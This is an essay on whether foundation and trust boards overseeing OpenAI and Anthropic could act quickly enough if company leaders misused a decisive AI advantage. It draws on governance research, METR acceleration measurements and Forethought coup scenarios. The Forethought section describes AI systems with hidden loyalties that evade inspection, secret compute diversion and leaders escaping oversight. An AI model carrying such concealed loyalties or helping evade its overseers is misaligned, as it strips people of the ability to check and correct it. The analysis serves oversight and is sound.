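# Could foundation boards act fast enough to check AI company leaders who hold a decisive advantage?

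## Foundation control and the three delays that matter

An industrial foundation, which some lawyers prefer to call an enterprise foundation, is a self-governing nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business. Typically a company's founder sets one up, gives it the shares and writes a charter stating its purposes, instead of leaving the company to heirs or selling it to investors. Danish law makes that gift irrevocable. The foundation itself has no owners. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) explain in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* that nobody can buy such a foundation or vote its board out. The board members (trustees) mostly elect their own successors, and in Denmark they draw fixed pay with no stock options. State supervisors check that the foundation obeys the law and its charter, but can replace trustees only for gross violations. Private parties generally have no standing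 to sue over mismanagement. So if trustees are slow to act, hardly anyone has the authority to hurry them.

Foundation control is most common in Northern Europe. Companies in which industrial foundations hold significant stakes make up half of the C20, the index of Denmark's largest listed companies, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*. In the United States, a 1969 tax law effectively barred private foundations, which get their money from one or a few donors, from holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares. Other nonprofits face few such limits, and some American companies have recently come under their control.

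Carlsberg is the oldest case. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it became sole owner of his brewery when he died in 1887, according to the foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024). Hansmann and Thomsen, however, date its control to 1882. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the trustees from among its members. The charter requires them to keep at least 51% of the votes in the listed company, Carlsberg A/S, but no longer requires any fixed share of its capital. A foundation's share of the votes can be much larger than its share of the capital, as at the drug company Novo Nordisk. At the end of 2017, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's holding company had about 28% of the share capital and about 75% of the votes, according to the foundation, because some of its shares carry multiple votes.

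A nonprofit's reason for controlling a company affects what its trustees monitor. Eldar and Orberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income, such as Novo Nordisk, from those it controls to hold them to a social mission, such as OpenAI. Some are hybrids, such as the clothing company Patagonia, which funds environmental causes and also has a purpose trust that keeps its production in line with them. Trustees who depend on dividends will find out when those dividends are at risk. Misuse of an AI system may not show up in the accounts, and might even improve them for a while. The long Danish record of foundation control is therefore weaker evidence about AI companies than its length suggests.

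OpenAI and Anthropic are each wholly or partly controlled by a body of this kind. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust's control is only partial because, on the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule it. Most other large developers have nothing comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as plain for-profit companies.

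The LTBT is a trust, not a foundation, but researchers treat the difference as minor when the founder cannot undo the arrangement. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) counts irrevocable trusts as similar to foundations. The LTBT is less similar because it can be overridden. Both operating companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. PBC status does not put anyone above the directors; the foundation or trust does that.

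### From trustees to machines

Trustees appoint some or all of the company's board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. The chief executive and senior staff, together the management, direct the employees, who operate the machines. Trustees do not run the company themselves. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, states that managing Carlsberg A/S is a matter for the company's own supervisory board and executives.

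The last link matters little in a brewery but may be the most important one in an AI company, because the company's most valuable asset is a set of files containing its model weights. These are the numbers that an AI model has learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Certain people hold the passwords to the storage, can start and stop jobs in the data centres, or are named on the account with the cloud provider. Operational control means practical command of the staff, computers, weights and accounts, as distinct from the legal right to command them. The two normally coincide, because people do what the chief executive tells them and nobody disputes who that is.

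Foundations that send orders down this chain also depend on it for information. The Carlsberg Foundation keeps itself informed through its members on the company board and regular dialogue with the company's management. This is sensible when the managers are honest, but if they are the problem, the trustees are relying for evidence on the people they need to check.

Trustees vary in how close they are to the company. All five Carlsberg trustees used to join the company board automatically, but since spring 2023 only two do, on a board of thirteen. Under OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, by contrast, all but one of the Foundation's directors were to sit on the company board as well, and a second was to leave it within a year. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member of both boards. Anthropic's trustees are outside the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs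 to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the latest appointment in October, when the other three trustees were a former chair of the Federal Reserve and the heads of a global health organisation and a security think tank.

Trustees who double as company directors will see more, and sooner. They will also have approved many of the decisions they might later need to question, and a chief executive who sits among them will probably learn of their doubts early. Outsiders have cleaner hands and less to go on. (Hansmann and Thomsen measure this separation as "managerial distance" and relate it to company profits, which is a different matter from catching misconduct.)

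Unfilled board seats are also a problem. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the LTBT has the right to choose four of the company's seven directors, but in early October 2026 it had not yet filled a seat that had been vacant since May. That left it with three of the six directors then serving, one short of a majority.

### A decisive AI advantage

An AI company can lead its market by having more customers, more revenue or a better model than its rivals, but others can still take that kind of lead away. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue grew by 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion. A market leader also needs its customers to stay and its suppliers to deliver, and it has to obey the courts.

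A decisive AI advantage is a lead in AI capability large enough that its holders could override rivals, regulators or their own overseers. The idea comes from "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an advantage "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this definition and applies the term to companies as well as states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a newer definition that adds duration, in which the holder gets its way across all levers of power and can keep that position indefinitely.

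In the usual account, a company gains a decisive advantage by automating much of AI research. Once AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, each generation speeds up the next, and a small head start can grow into a large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that in a fast enough take-off "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

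Many people doubt that an AI company could gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no single step in capability need be decisive. For example, a company at level 30 of AI development might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29. Rivals can also narrow the gap by stealing the leader's weights or training their own models on its outputs, and a frightened state might sabotage its data centres. In a very rapid take-off, the company might lose control of its own systems, and then no human would hold the advantage. Patell and Guest add that a country seeking such an advantage would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require meeting a set of difficult technical conditions.

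These are good objections to the idea that a company could dominate the world, particularly against nuclear-armed states. They are much less reassuring about whether trustees could check the company's leaders. Leaders who could never subdue a country might still manage to shut out a handful of part-time overseers, drag out a lawsuit and keep the data centres running in the meantime. They could gain a decisive advantage over their own board well before they had one over anybody else. That advantage might never arrive, and trustees would then have as much time as they have always had, but the question here is what happens if it does.

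### Three delays and one window

Suppose that a company's leaders hold a large and growing lead and start to misuse it. The trustees succeed only if

*detection time + decision time + enforcement time < response window.*

Detection time runs from the start of the misconduct until the trustees have evidence they can act on. Decision time runs from then until the trustees make a valid decision. Enforcement time runs from that decision until the leaders lose operational control. The response window runs from the start of the misconduct until the leaders could ignore, reverse or outlast their removal.

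A board's time to act starts running out when the misconduct begins, whether or not anyone has noticed. Even if trustees vote within a day of hearing about it, most of that time may already have passed.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the sum works. A company's leaders secretly divert computers to their own project, which within 30 days will make them impossible to remove.

| Invented case (window: 30 days) | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Total | Outcome |
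|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning, staff cooperate | 12 days | 3 days | 10 days | 25 days | In time, by 5 days |
| Late warning, staff cooperate | 28 days | 1 day | 10 days | 39 days | Too late, by 9 days |
| Early warning, leaders resist | 12 days | 1 day | 20 days | 33 days | Too late, by 3 days |

In the table, the only trustees who succeed are also the slowest to vote. The trustees in the other two cases decide in a single day, and they would have failed even if they had decided instantly, because the totals would still be 38 and 32 days. A faster vote can save at most the time the vote would have taken, so if trustees already decide within days, nearly all the remaining gains come from finding out sooner or enforcing the decision faster.

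Real cases are more complicated than the sum, partly because the quantities affect one another. Trustees choose how much evidence to require, and a board that will act on one credible warning has a shorter detection time than a board that waits for an outside investigation, but it will also dismiss more innocent people. Leaders who learn of an investigation may hurry, which shortens the window. Trustees who have already agreed on an interim chief executive save time on both the decision and the handover. An early partial measure, such as freezing the suspect project's access to computers, could lengthen the window if it holds. Nobody involved will know the length of the window at the time, so trustees have to act on a guess. Overestimating it would do much more harm than underestimating it, at least if the lead really is decisive.

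### Blocking a release, dismissing a chief executive, regaining control

Trustees may be able to stop the company without being able to stop its leaders. Three different tasks are involved, and trustees could manage one of them and fail at the next.

Blocking a product release is the easiest step for a foundation board. OpenAI's Foundation has the power to halt the release of a model. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan, lists this power separately from the power to hire and fire company directors. Releases are public, so the trustees could learn from the news if management defied them. But a model that the public cannot use may still be running inside the company, writing code, doing research and working on its successor. Leaders pursuing a decisive advantage might not much mind a blocked release, because it leaves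 them as the model's only users.

Dismissing a chief executive takes at least one more step, since the decision belongs to the company board. One board vote may be enough if the directors agree with the trustees. Otherwise, the trustees must first replace them, and the new directors must then meet, vote and put somebody else in charge. These steps settle only who has the right to give orders. That is usually enough, because most dismissed executives leave and take any dispute to lawyers.

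Regaining operational control from a leader who refuses to leave is a different kind of task. A court can confirm who the chief executive is, but the new management still has to cancel the old management's access, persuade cloud providers to follow its instructions, and win over enough engineers to keep control of the systems. The engineers who know how to do this may side with the old management, some because they helped with the misconduct and others because they think the trustees are wrong.

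The weights are the hardest part to control, since someone can copy them to a disk and carry them out of the building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally place AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Insiders who already have access do not need to break in. Trustees could not be sure of recovering every copy, but they might recover the computers, and a stolen copy is far less useful without them. A few machines may be enough to run a model, but keeping a growing lead over the rest of the industry takes data centres. Enforcement time therefore depends above all on how soon the old leaders lose control of those data centres.

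## Scenario analysis: how quickly leaders could move beyond reach

No AI company's leaders are known to have used a decisive advantage to act before their trustees could stop them, so nobody has measured how long trustees would have to respond. Researchers instead use scenario analysis, describing a chain of events that would put leaders beyond reach and asking whether each link is plausible. The closest work to this question is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It is about seizing a state rather than defying a board, but all three of the risks it describes can start inside an AI company, and each would also remove a check that trustees rely on.

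The authors assume AI systems far beyond any that existed when they wrote the scenarios, able to outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. They note broad disagreement about when, if ever, AI will surpass human experts, but think it likely enough to be worth preparing for.

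### Which checks the leaders would escape

Anyone who wants to misuse a company today needs other people's help. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. People can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, but an AI workforce loyal to a few leaders would do none of these things. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would hurt productivity. Nobody is plotting anything at that point, but the company ends up with a workforce that will not object later.

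Replacing employees with AI would lengthen both detection time and enforcement time, because employees are a likely source of early warning and a new chief executive needs them to regain control of the systems. A lot depends on whom the systems obey, though. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and it expects pressure on companies to make their systems follow the law and established rules. An AI workforce trained to obey whoever the company board has lawfully appointed would help trustees, because the new chief executive would control it from the day of the vote without having to win over any engineers. Unfortunately, management makes this choice, probably long before any dispute.

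An AI system with a hidden loyalty could defeat inspection by appearing to serve the company while really working for one person. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system unnoticed, because it would take a large amount of technical work. It worries more about a later stage, when AI does most of that work and few humans are watching. Outside auditors might then have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model's internals and training data. Detection methods will also improve, and Forethought leaves open whether detection or concealment will be ahead.

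If trustees suspected that the company's AI systems were secretly loyal to someone, they could not tell when enforcement was complete. They might dismiss the chief executive, cancel every password and take back the data centres, and still not know whom the systems served.

Exclusive access would remove a cruder check on leaders, that other people have tools about as good as theirs. Forethought expects the strongest systems to end up in fewer hands, partly because rising costs will leave fewer companies and partly because companies will keep dangerous capabilities away from most of their employees. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted use, citing productivity. This risk is the closest of the three to present practice, because companies already run new models internally for months before releasing them. When Forethought wrote, no rule required companies to disclose what those models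 could do. Trustees who take advice from a publicly available model therefore use an older tool than the people they oversee.

The risks also make one another worse. Leaders with sole use of the best systems would find it easier to build open or hidden loyalties into AI systems, and to make the hidden ones harder to detect. Forethought proposes safeguards against all three risks, including audits and wider sharing of access.

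### From a research lead to power over institutions

A highly capable AI model does not by itself give a company's leaders control of armed force. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and three of them work only if the armed forces have already deployed autonomous systems. In the fourth, the plotters secretly build a force of their own. Forethought also considers more traditional coups, in which AI mainly supplies advice and propaganda. It expects armies to be cautious about autonomous systems, although it thinks competition between states will push them to hurry. A state that automates its forces gradually and buys from several suppliers is therefore better protected, because a company's leaders would have much less to seize.

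Slow adoption of AI in the wider economy helps trustees less, because AI companies adopt their own products fastest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day of human work. Before June, the total for human work had been larger.

Leaders could defy their board without an army if they kept control of the data centres, which depend on electricity, money and suppliers who keep accepting their instructions. Outsiders can withdraw all of these, and a court can order them to. This is probably a better hope for trustees than anything they could do inside the company, because a research breakthrough would not quickly end the need to pay for electricity. A breakthrough might, however, help the leaders argue their case in court or conceal who is responsible for which bills.

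### Forecasts of compressed progress

The time available to trustees would depend partly on how fast AI systems improve. Forethought's best-known estimate comes from Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a burst of progress in which AI systems improve AI algorithms and data without needing more chips. The paper estimates about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

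Those percentages apply once AI can do all the work of AI research, so they are not forecasts for next year. They also depend on three quantities that nobody knows well: how much full automation would speed up research at the start, how quickly new improvements would become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that guesswork strongly influences their results. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, mentions economic models in which automation squeezes many years of progress into months, and says that significant disagreement remains among forecasters.

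### What METR measured at Anthropic

By late 2026, measurements were available as well as forecasts. Staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade.

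*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that an index Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before, as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

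The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust. A reasonable reading is that the speed-up is real, that "about two" is the best single estimate, and that outsiders can't narrow the range much.

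A more awkward objection is that AI agents may not have caused the speedup at Anthropic, which may simply have been late to an improvement OpenAI had already made. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of brief posts opened in 2024, compares the two companies. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that companies started training models to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models show a similar jump, but only in late 2025.

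If so, the speed-up is a single step and need not lead to another. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about what has kept the pace up since then, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that might settle the matter. The difference matters a lot to trustees, because a single step to double speed would reduce their margin, while a speed-up that feeds itself could eventually eliminate it. They would also need to hear about it promptly, and they might not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

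### What agents do at OpenAI

METR measured results, whereas OpenAI has published figures on the work itself. They concern agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing code or running an experiment. A second *Research acceleration* report followed the September one in November 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated the share of delegated tasks that agents completed with no human stepping in:

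| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the gain may come from learning what agents are good at. The agents' performance also varies by task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

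These figures are fairly good news for trustees, for now. In September OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced, and more than half of the successful tasks in the longer category had needed at least one human intervention. A secret project at such a company would need a good many people who knew about it, any of whom could call a trustee. But their number may fall quickly. Anthropic, using a different measure, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, against less than 1% in February. (To lead meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision.)

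Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue against the fastest forecasts. His measure is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks put this at 33 times what OpenAI observed internally and 41 times what Google did. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, was more than 100 times too high. Naam says the gap is widening.

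That is a strong reason to distrust any scenario in which agents soon run whole projects alone. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, because agents that fail half the time can still save their users a great deal of work. Measures other than benchmarks are also not always more reassuring. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code before any further training. The error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This result covers one company and one set of test data, and a given fall in prediction error may matter a lot or a little in practice. Still, two respectable measures put the speed-up at about two times and about seven times, so anyone who speaks of "the pace of AI" should say which measure they mean.

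### Progress between two board meetings

Suppose that trustees meet every quarter. The amount of former progress that passes between two meetings is three months multiplied by the new pace.

| Pace compared with before | Former progress between quarterly meetings | Interval that would hold it to three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | about 6 weeks |
| 5 times | 15 months | 18 days |
| 10 times | 30 months | 9 days |

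METR's estimate supports only the top row. A board in that position could keep up by meeting twice as often, which would be inconvenient but manageable for part-time trustees. At ten times the earlier pace, a board that met in January and again in April would find that systems had made progress that used to take two and a half years. Meeting every nine days might not help much unless someone had prepared evidence worth discussing. The table also assumes a steady pace. If the pace rose evenly from two to four times the earlier rate over those three months, systems would make progress that used to take nine months, while trustees relying on the January figure would expect six.

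**Computing power** is the main reason to doubt the lower rows. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's overall progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment.) Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply the whole acceleration. Say that each used to contribute half. Then software must improve *k* times as fast as before, where

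*½ × 1 + ½ × k = 2*, which gives *k = 3*.

Better software, in turn, takes both research labour and computers to test ideas on. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the rate of software improvement is proportional to the square root of labour times computers. Tripling that rate with the same computers therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

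By the same formula, going faster still takes far more labour. At five times the old overall pace of progress, *k* is 9 and researchers need 81 times the labour. At ten times the pace, *k* is 19 and they need 361 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI labour can multiply in a way that human labour cannot, but each extra copy uses chips that could have run experiments. OpenAI's September report likewise calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. METR, however, saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic accelerating further over the next year. Cotra thinks the speed-ups could compound very rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Nobody knows whether such a simple formula holds so far outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

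Trustees could also slow a company by withholding scarce computing power, but they would need to withhold enough of it. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips allotted to those models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. Freezing one suspect project might therefore do little to slow a company, even if everyone complies.

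**Close rivals** also limit the lead. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor when it begins to progress at five times the old pace. By the next quarterly meeting, it has made fifteen months of progress at the old pace and the competitor has made three, so its lead has grown from three months of progress to fifteen. The competitor has now reached the level at which the leader sped up, and if it speeds up by as much, the lead stops growing. A fast follower can therefore cap the gap, but by then a few months on the calendar could amount to a very large lead.

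OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI is speeding up their research, so the leader in 2026 seems to have serious competition. Forethought thinks that executives could abuse their position even if several companies were equally capable. That seems right for trustees in particular, since they can't learn what their own chief executive is doing from a competitor's model. However, a strong competitor could help them check. Trustees could hire its AI, which would be almost as good as the system they want inspected, and its staff would be eager to find faults.

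### A window nobody has observed

Recent forecasts of the pace of AI progress have tended to be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that the company's research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Trustees would be unwise to base their plans on the slow forecasts.

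Even a perfect forecast of the pace of AI progress would not show how much time a board would have to respond. That also depends on how much capability a leader needs to outmanoeuvre a board, and there are no data on this. A stubborn chief executive with good lawyers might manage it with today's models, while another with vastly better models might fail because a cloud provider obeyed a court order. The length of the response window in a scenario is therefore the writer's assumption, and the thirty days in the invented example above could as well have been three days or three years.

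A scenario also can't give the probability of the whole chain. Five steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, all happen only 33% of the time, and a vivid story makes that easy to forget. The opposite mistake is to conclude that leaders can't move beyond reach because one scenario fails, when they may have routes that no researcher has thought of. Scenario writers must also decide how alert the trustees are, how much they ask and whether they stand firm, and real foundations provide evidence on those points.

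## What statistical studies show about foundation oversight

One worry about industrial foundations is that they oversee companies slowly and by consensus, which might suit a brewery but not an AI company whose leaders could soon be beyond their control. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, mostly in Denmark, which has enough foundation-owned companies to compare. Thomsen's *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* (2026), a Danish-language review, puts the research on foundation ownership at less than 1% of the size of the literature on family companies or other common types of owner. Thomsen also co-wrote most of the Danish studies, so they are not really independent checks on one another.

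### Managerial distance and profits

The main study is Hansmann and Thomsen's, which covers 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and compares them with one another instead of with investor-owned companies. Their foundations varied a lot. At one extreme, the same people sat on both boards and the foundation had no office or staff of its own. At the other, the two had separate boards and premises, and the foundation might control several companies. Managerial distance is a score from 0 to 6, with one point for each of these conditions:

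- No more than two trustees also sit on the company board.
- Somebody other than the foundation owns part of the company's share capital.
- The company's shares trade on a stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter states a general charitable purpose.

The average score was 2.2. Hansmann and Thomsen expected distant trustees to do better because managers have fewer chances to lobby them, they identify with the foundation more than with the company, and they are less prone to groupthink. Such trustees should see the company roughly as a profit-seeking outside owner would.

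The study measured performance by sales growth, return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) and return on assets (profit before interest and tax as a share of everything the company owns). Each extra point of distance was associated with about one percentage point more return on assets, a large difference given that the average was 5.1%. Return on equity showed a similar pattern, but sales growth did not. The result held after controlling for size, debt, industry and year, but it was weak among smaller companies and those the foundation owned outright, neither of which describes OpenAI or Anthropic.

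Separation of the two boards accounted for more of this than any other component. Complete separation, however, did not go with high returns:

| Share of trustees who also sit on the company board | Share of observations | Return on equity | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 20.4% | 9.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 17% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
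| 75% to under 100% | 3% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 7.7% | 4.0% |

Companies did best when one or two foundation trustees sat on their boards, so a little overlap seems to be better than either none or a lot. This is why Thomsen's 2026 review can describe a later version of the same research as showing the value of board representation, which sounds like the opposite of distance. Anthropic's trust belongs in the table's top row, with no overlap, and OpenAI's Foundation belongs near the bottom, with a lot. Returns were low in both places, but the top row rests on only about 38 yearly observations, so it is weak evidence against wholly outside trustees.

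Profitable companies might find it easier to list their shares or buy other companies, which would give them more distance. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen scored 84 of the companies on their 1998 arrangements. Distance in 1998 predicted return on assets in 2003 to 2008, but return on assets in 1998 did not predict later distance. If profits were driving distance, it should have fallen when the financial crisis cut the average return from 5.6% to 4.3%, but average distance rose slightly. Foundation directors also told the researchers that they had given little thought to these arrangements, and many boards seem to have taken their shape by accident.

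These tests make it unlikely that profits caused the distance, but they do not rule out a third factor that caused both. A founder with good judgement might have built a better company and also set up a more independent foundation, and both could last for decades.

### How often managers leave

Chief executive turnover is more direct evidence of whether trustees act. About 6.5% of the chief executives in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample changed each year, or roughly one change per company every fifteen years, which is low by international standards. Each extra point of distance was associated with 1.91 times the odds of a change, enough to raise a yearly chance of 5% to about 9%. Poor returns made a change more likely where trustees were distant, but had no significant effect at companies that scored zero for distance. The researchers could not tell dismissals from retirements, so some of these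 changes may have had nothing to do with the trustees.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012. After adjusting for the number of managers, company size and results, foundation-owned companies lost 0.07 fewer managers a year than other companies and about 0.03 fewer than family-owned ones. Before these adjustments, they lost more managers than other companies, 0.13 a year against 0.07, but only because they had more managers to lose.

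The difference disappeared when a company lost money. In the year after a loss, exits rose by 0.026 at other companies, and by a further 0.086 at foundation-owned ones. Adding that extra reaction to the usual difference gives

*−0.070 + 0.086 = +0.016,*

so after a loss, foundation-owned companies parted with managers about as often as anyone else. (Among companies with at least 100 employees, the extra reaction was smaller and not statistically significant.) Thomsen and colleagues say that foundation boards appear to "react swiftly", but in annual data that can only mean within a year or so. A chief executive who left a week after the bad news and one who left eleven months later look the same.

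*The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014), an earlier working paper on similar data, found that the odds of an executive leaving a larger company in a given year were about 20% lower under foundation ownership. (Several foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, supported the research project.) When the company made a loss, executives were no safer than elsewhere. Company directors may have been safer, since losses raised their odds of leaving by less than at other large companies. That result was significant only at the 10% level, and it disappeared in a test using the previous year's losses. If the effect is real, it matters for AI companies because their foundations' trustees may have to replace directors before anyone can dismiss the chief executive.

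The word "slowly" is therefore about half right. Foundations are patient owners in good years, but they are no slower than other owners to part with executives after a bad one, at least when the problem is a loss visible in the accounts. Børsting and colleagues warn that patience can become procrastination, although there is little sign of this in their figures for executives.

German evidence suggests that it matters who the trustees are. *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, by Block, Jarchow and colleagues, compared companies owned by family foundations, which support the founder's relatives, with those owned by charitable foundations. The companies owned by family foundations had better accounting results, as did companies with members of the founding family in management or on the supervisory board. Block and colleagues argue that some of the people who run charitable foundations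 lack the know-how or motivation to monitor a business. This explanation is a theory, and in Denmark Hansmann and Thomsen found no significant effect of having the family on the foundation board. The same problem could still arise at an AI company, because its trustees are meant to serve a public purpose and few people outside the industry know enough about the technology to challenge the managers on it.

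### Meetings, votes and staff

There is much less evidence that industrial foundations decide by consensus. The Danish studies above cover board seats, departures and profits, but none of them records how often trustees meet, how they vote or how long they take to decide. The claim may be true of a particular board, but it is not a finding of this research.

Hansmann and Thomsen compared 96 foundation boards with the boards of listed Danish companies. The average foundation board had six members, about the same as a listed company's. Foundation board members were 64 years old on average, compared with 55 at listed companies, and had served for nearly ten years, compared with about seven. Only 7% were under 50. At the largest foundations they earned about $13,600 a year, roughly a third of the usual fee at a listed company, and about a tenth of trustees received nothing. Most trustees seem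 to be near the end of their careers and doing the job part-time.

A board of six can meet by telephone at an hour's notice, so size is no obstacle to a fast decision. Knowing what to decide may be harder, because foundations of this kind have very few employees of their own, and about three-quarters of those in the study shared an address with the company. Hansmann and Thomsen tried adding a seventh component to their index, for whether a foundation had its own manager, but dropped it because it did not help predict performance. This is weak evidence that trustees can do without staff in an emergency, since an investigator who adds nothing to profits in an ordinary year might be indispensable during a crisis.

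Trustees usually act as owners rather than inspectors. According to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), they are expected at a minimum to appoint the company's directors and ratify major decisions on mergers and capital. They typically also want to approve the overall strategy and the choice of chief executive, and they receive regular financial briefings, which are a sensible way to find out if the company is losing money.

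Government supervision does little to speed up oversight. The Danish Foundation Authority can demand information and appoint an outside auditor or lawyer to investigate. Charter changes and extraordinary decisions that might endanger the foundation's purpose require its approval. The authority cannot intervene in business decisions, and it rarely uses its power to replace a board. In 2013 Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case, in which somebody had created a foundation to evade creditors. Some trustees have been prosecuted for favouring the company at the foundation's expense, but prosecution comes long after the decision.

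Denmark is probably the best case, because Thomsen knows of no other country with a law specifically for industrial foundations. Elsewhere, most foundation laws were written with grant-making charities in mind, according to ECGI's *Europe's quiet champions of responsible ownership deserve better law*. Officials who mostly check charities' grants are unlikely to notice that a company's managers have misused its computers.

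### Does distance help or hurt in an emergency?

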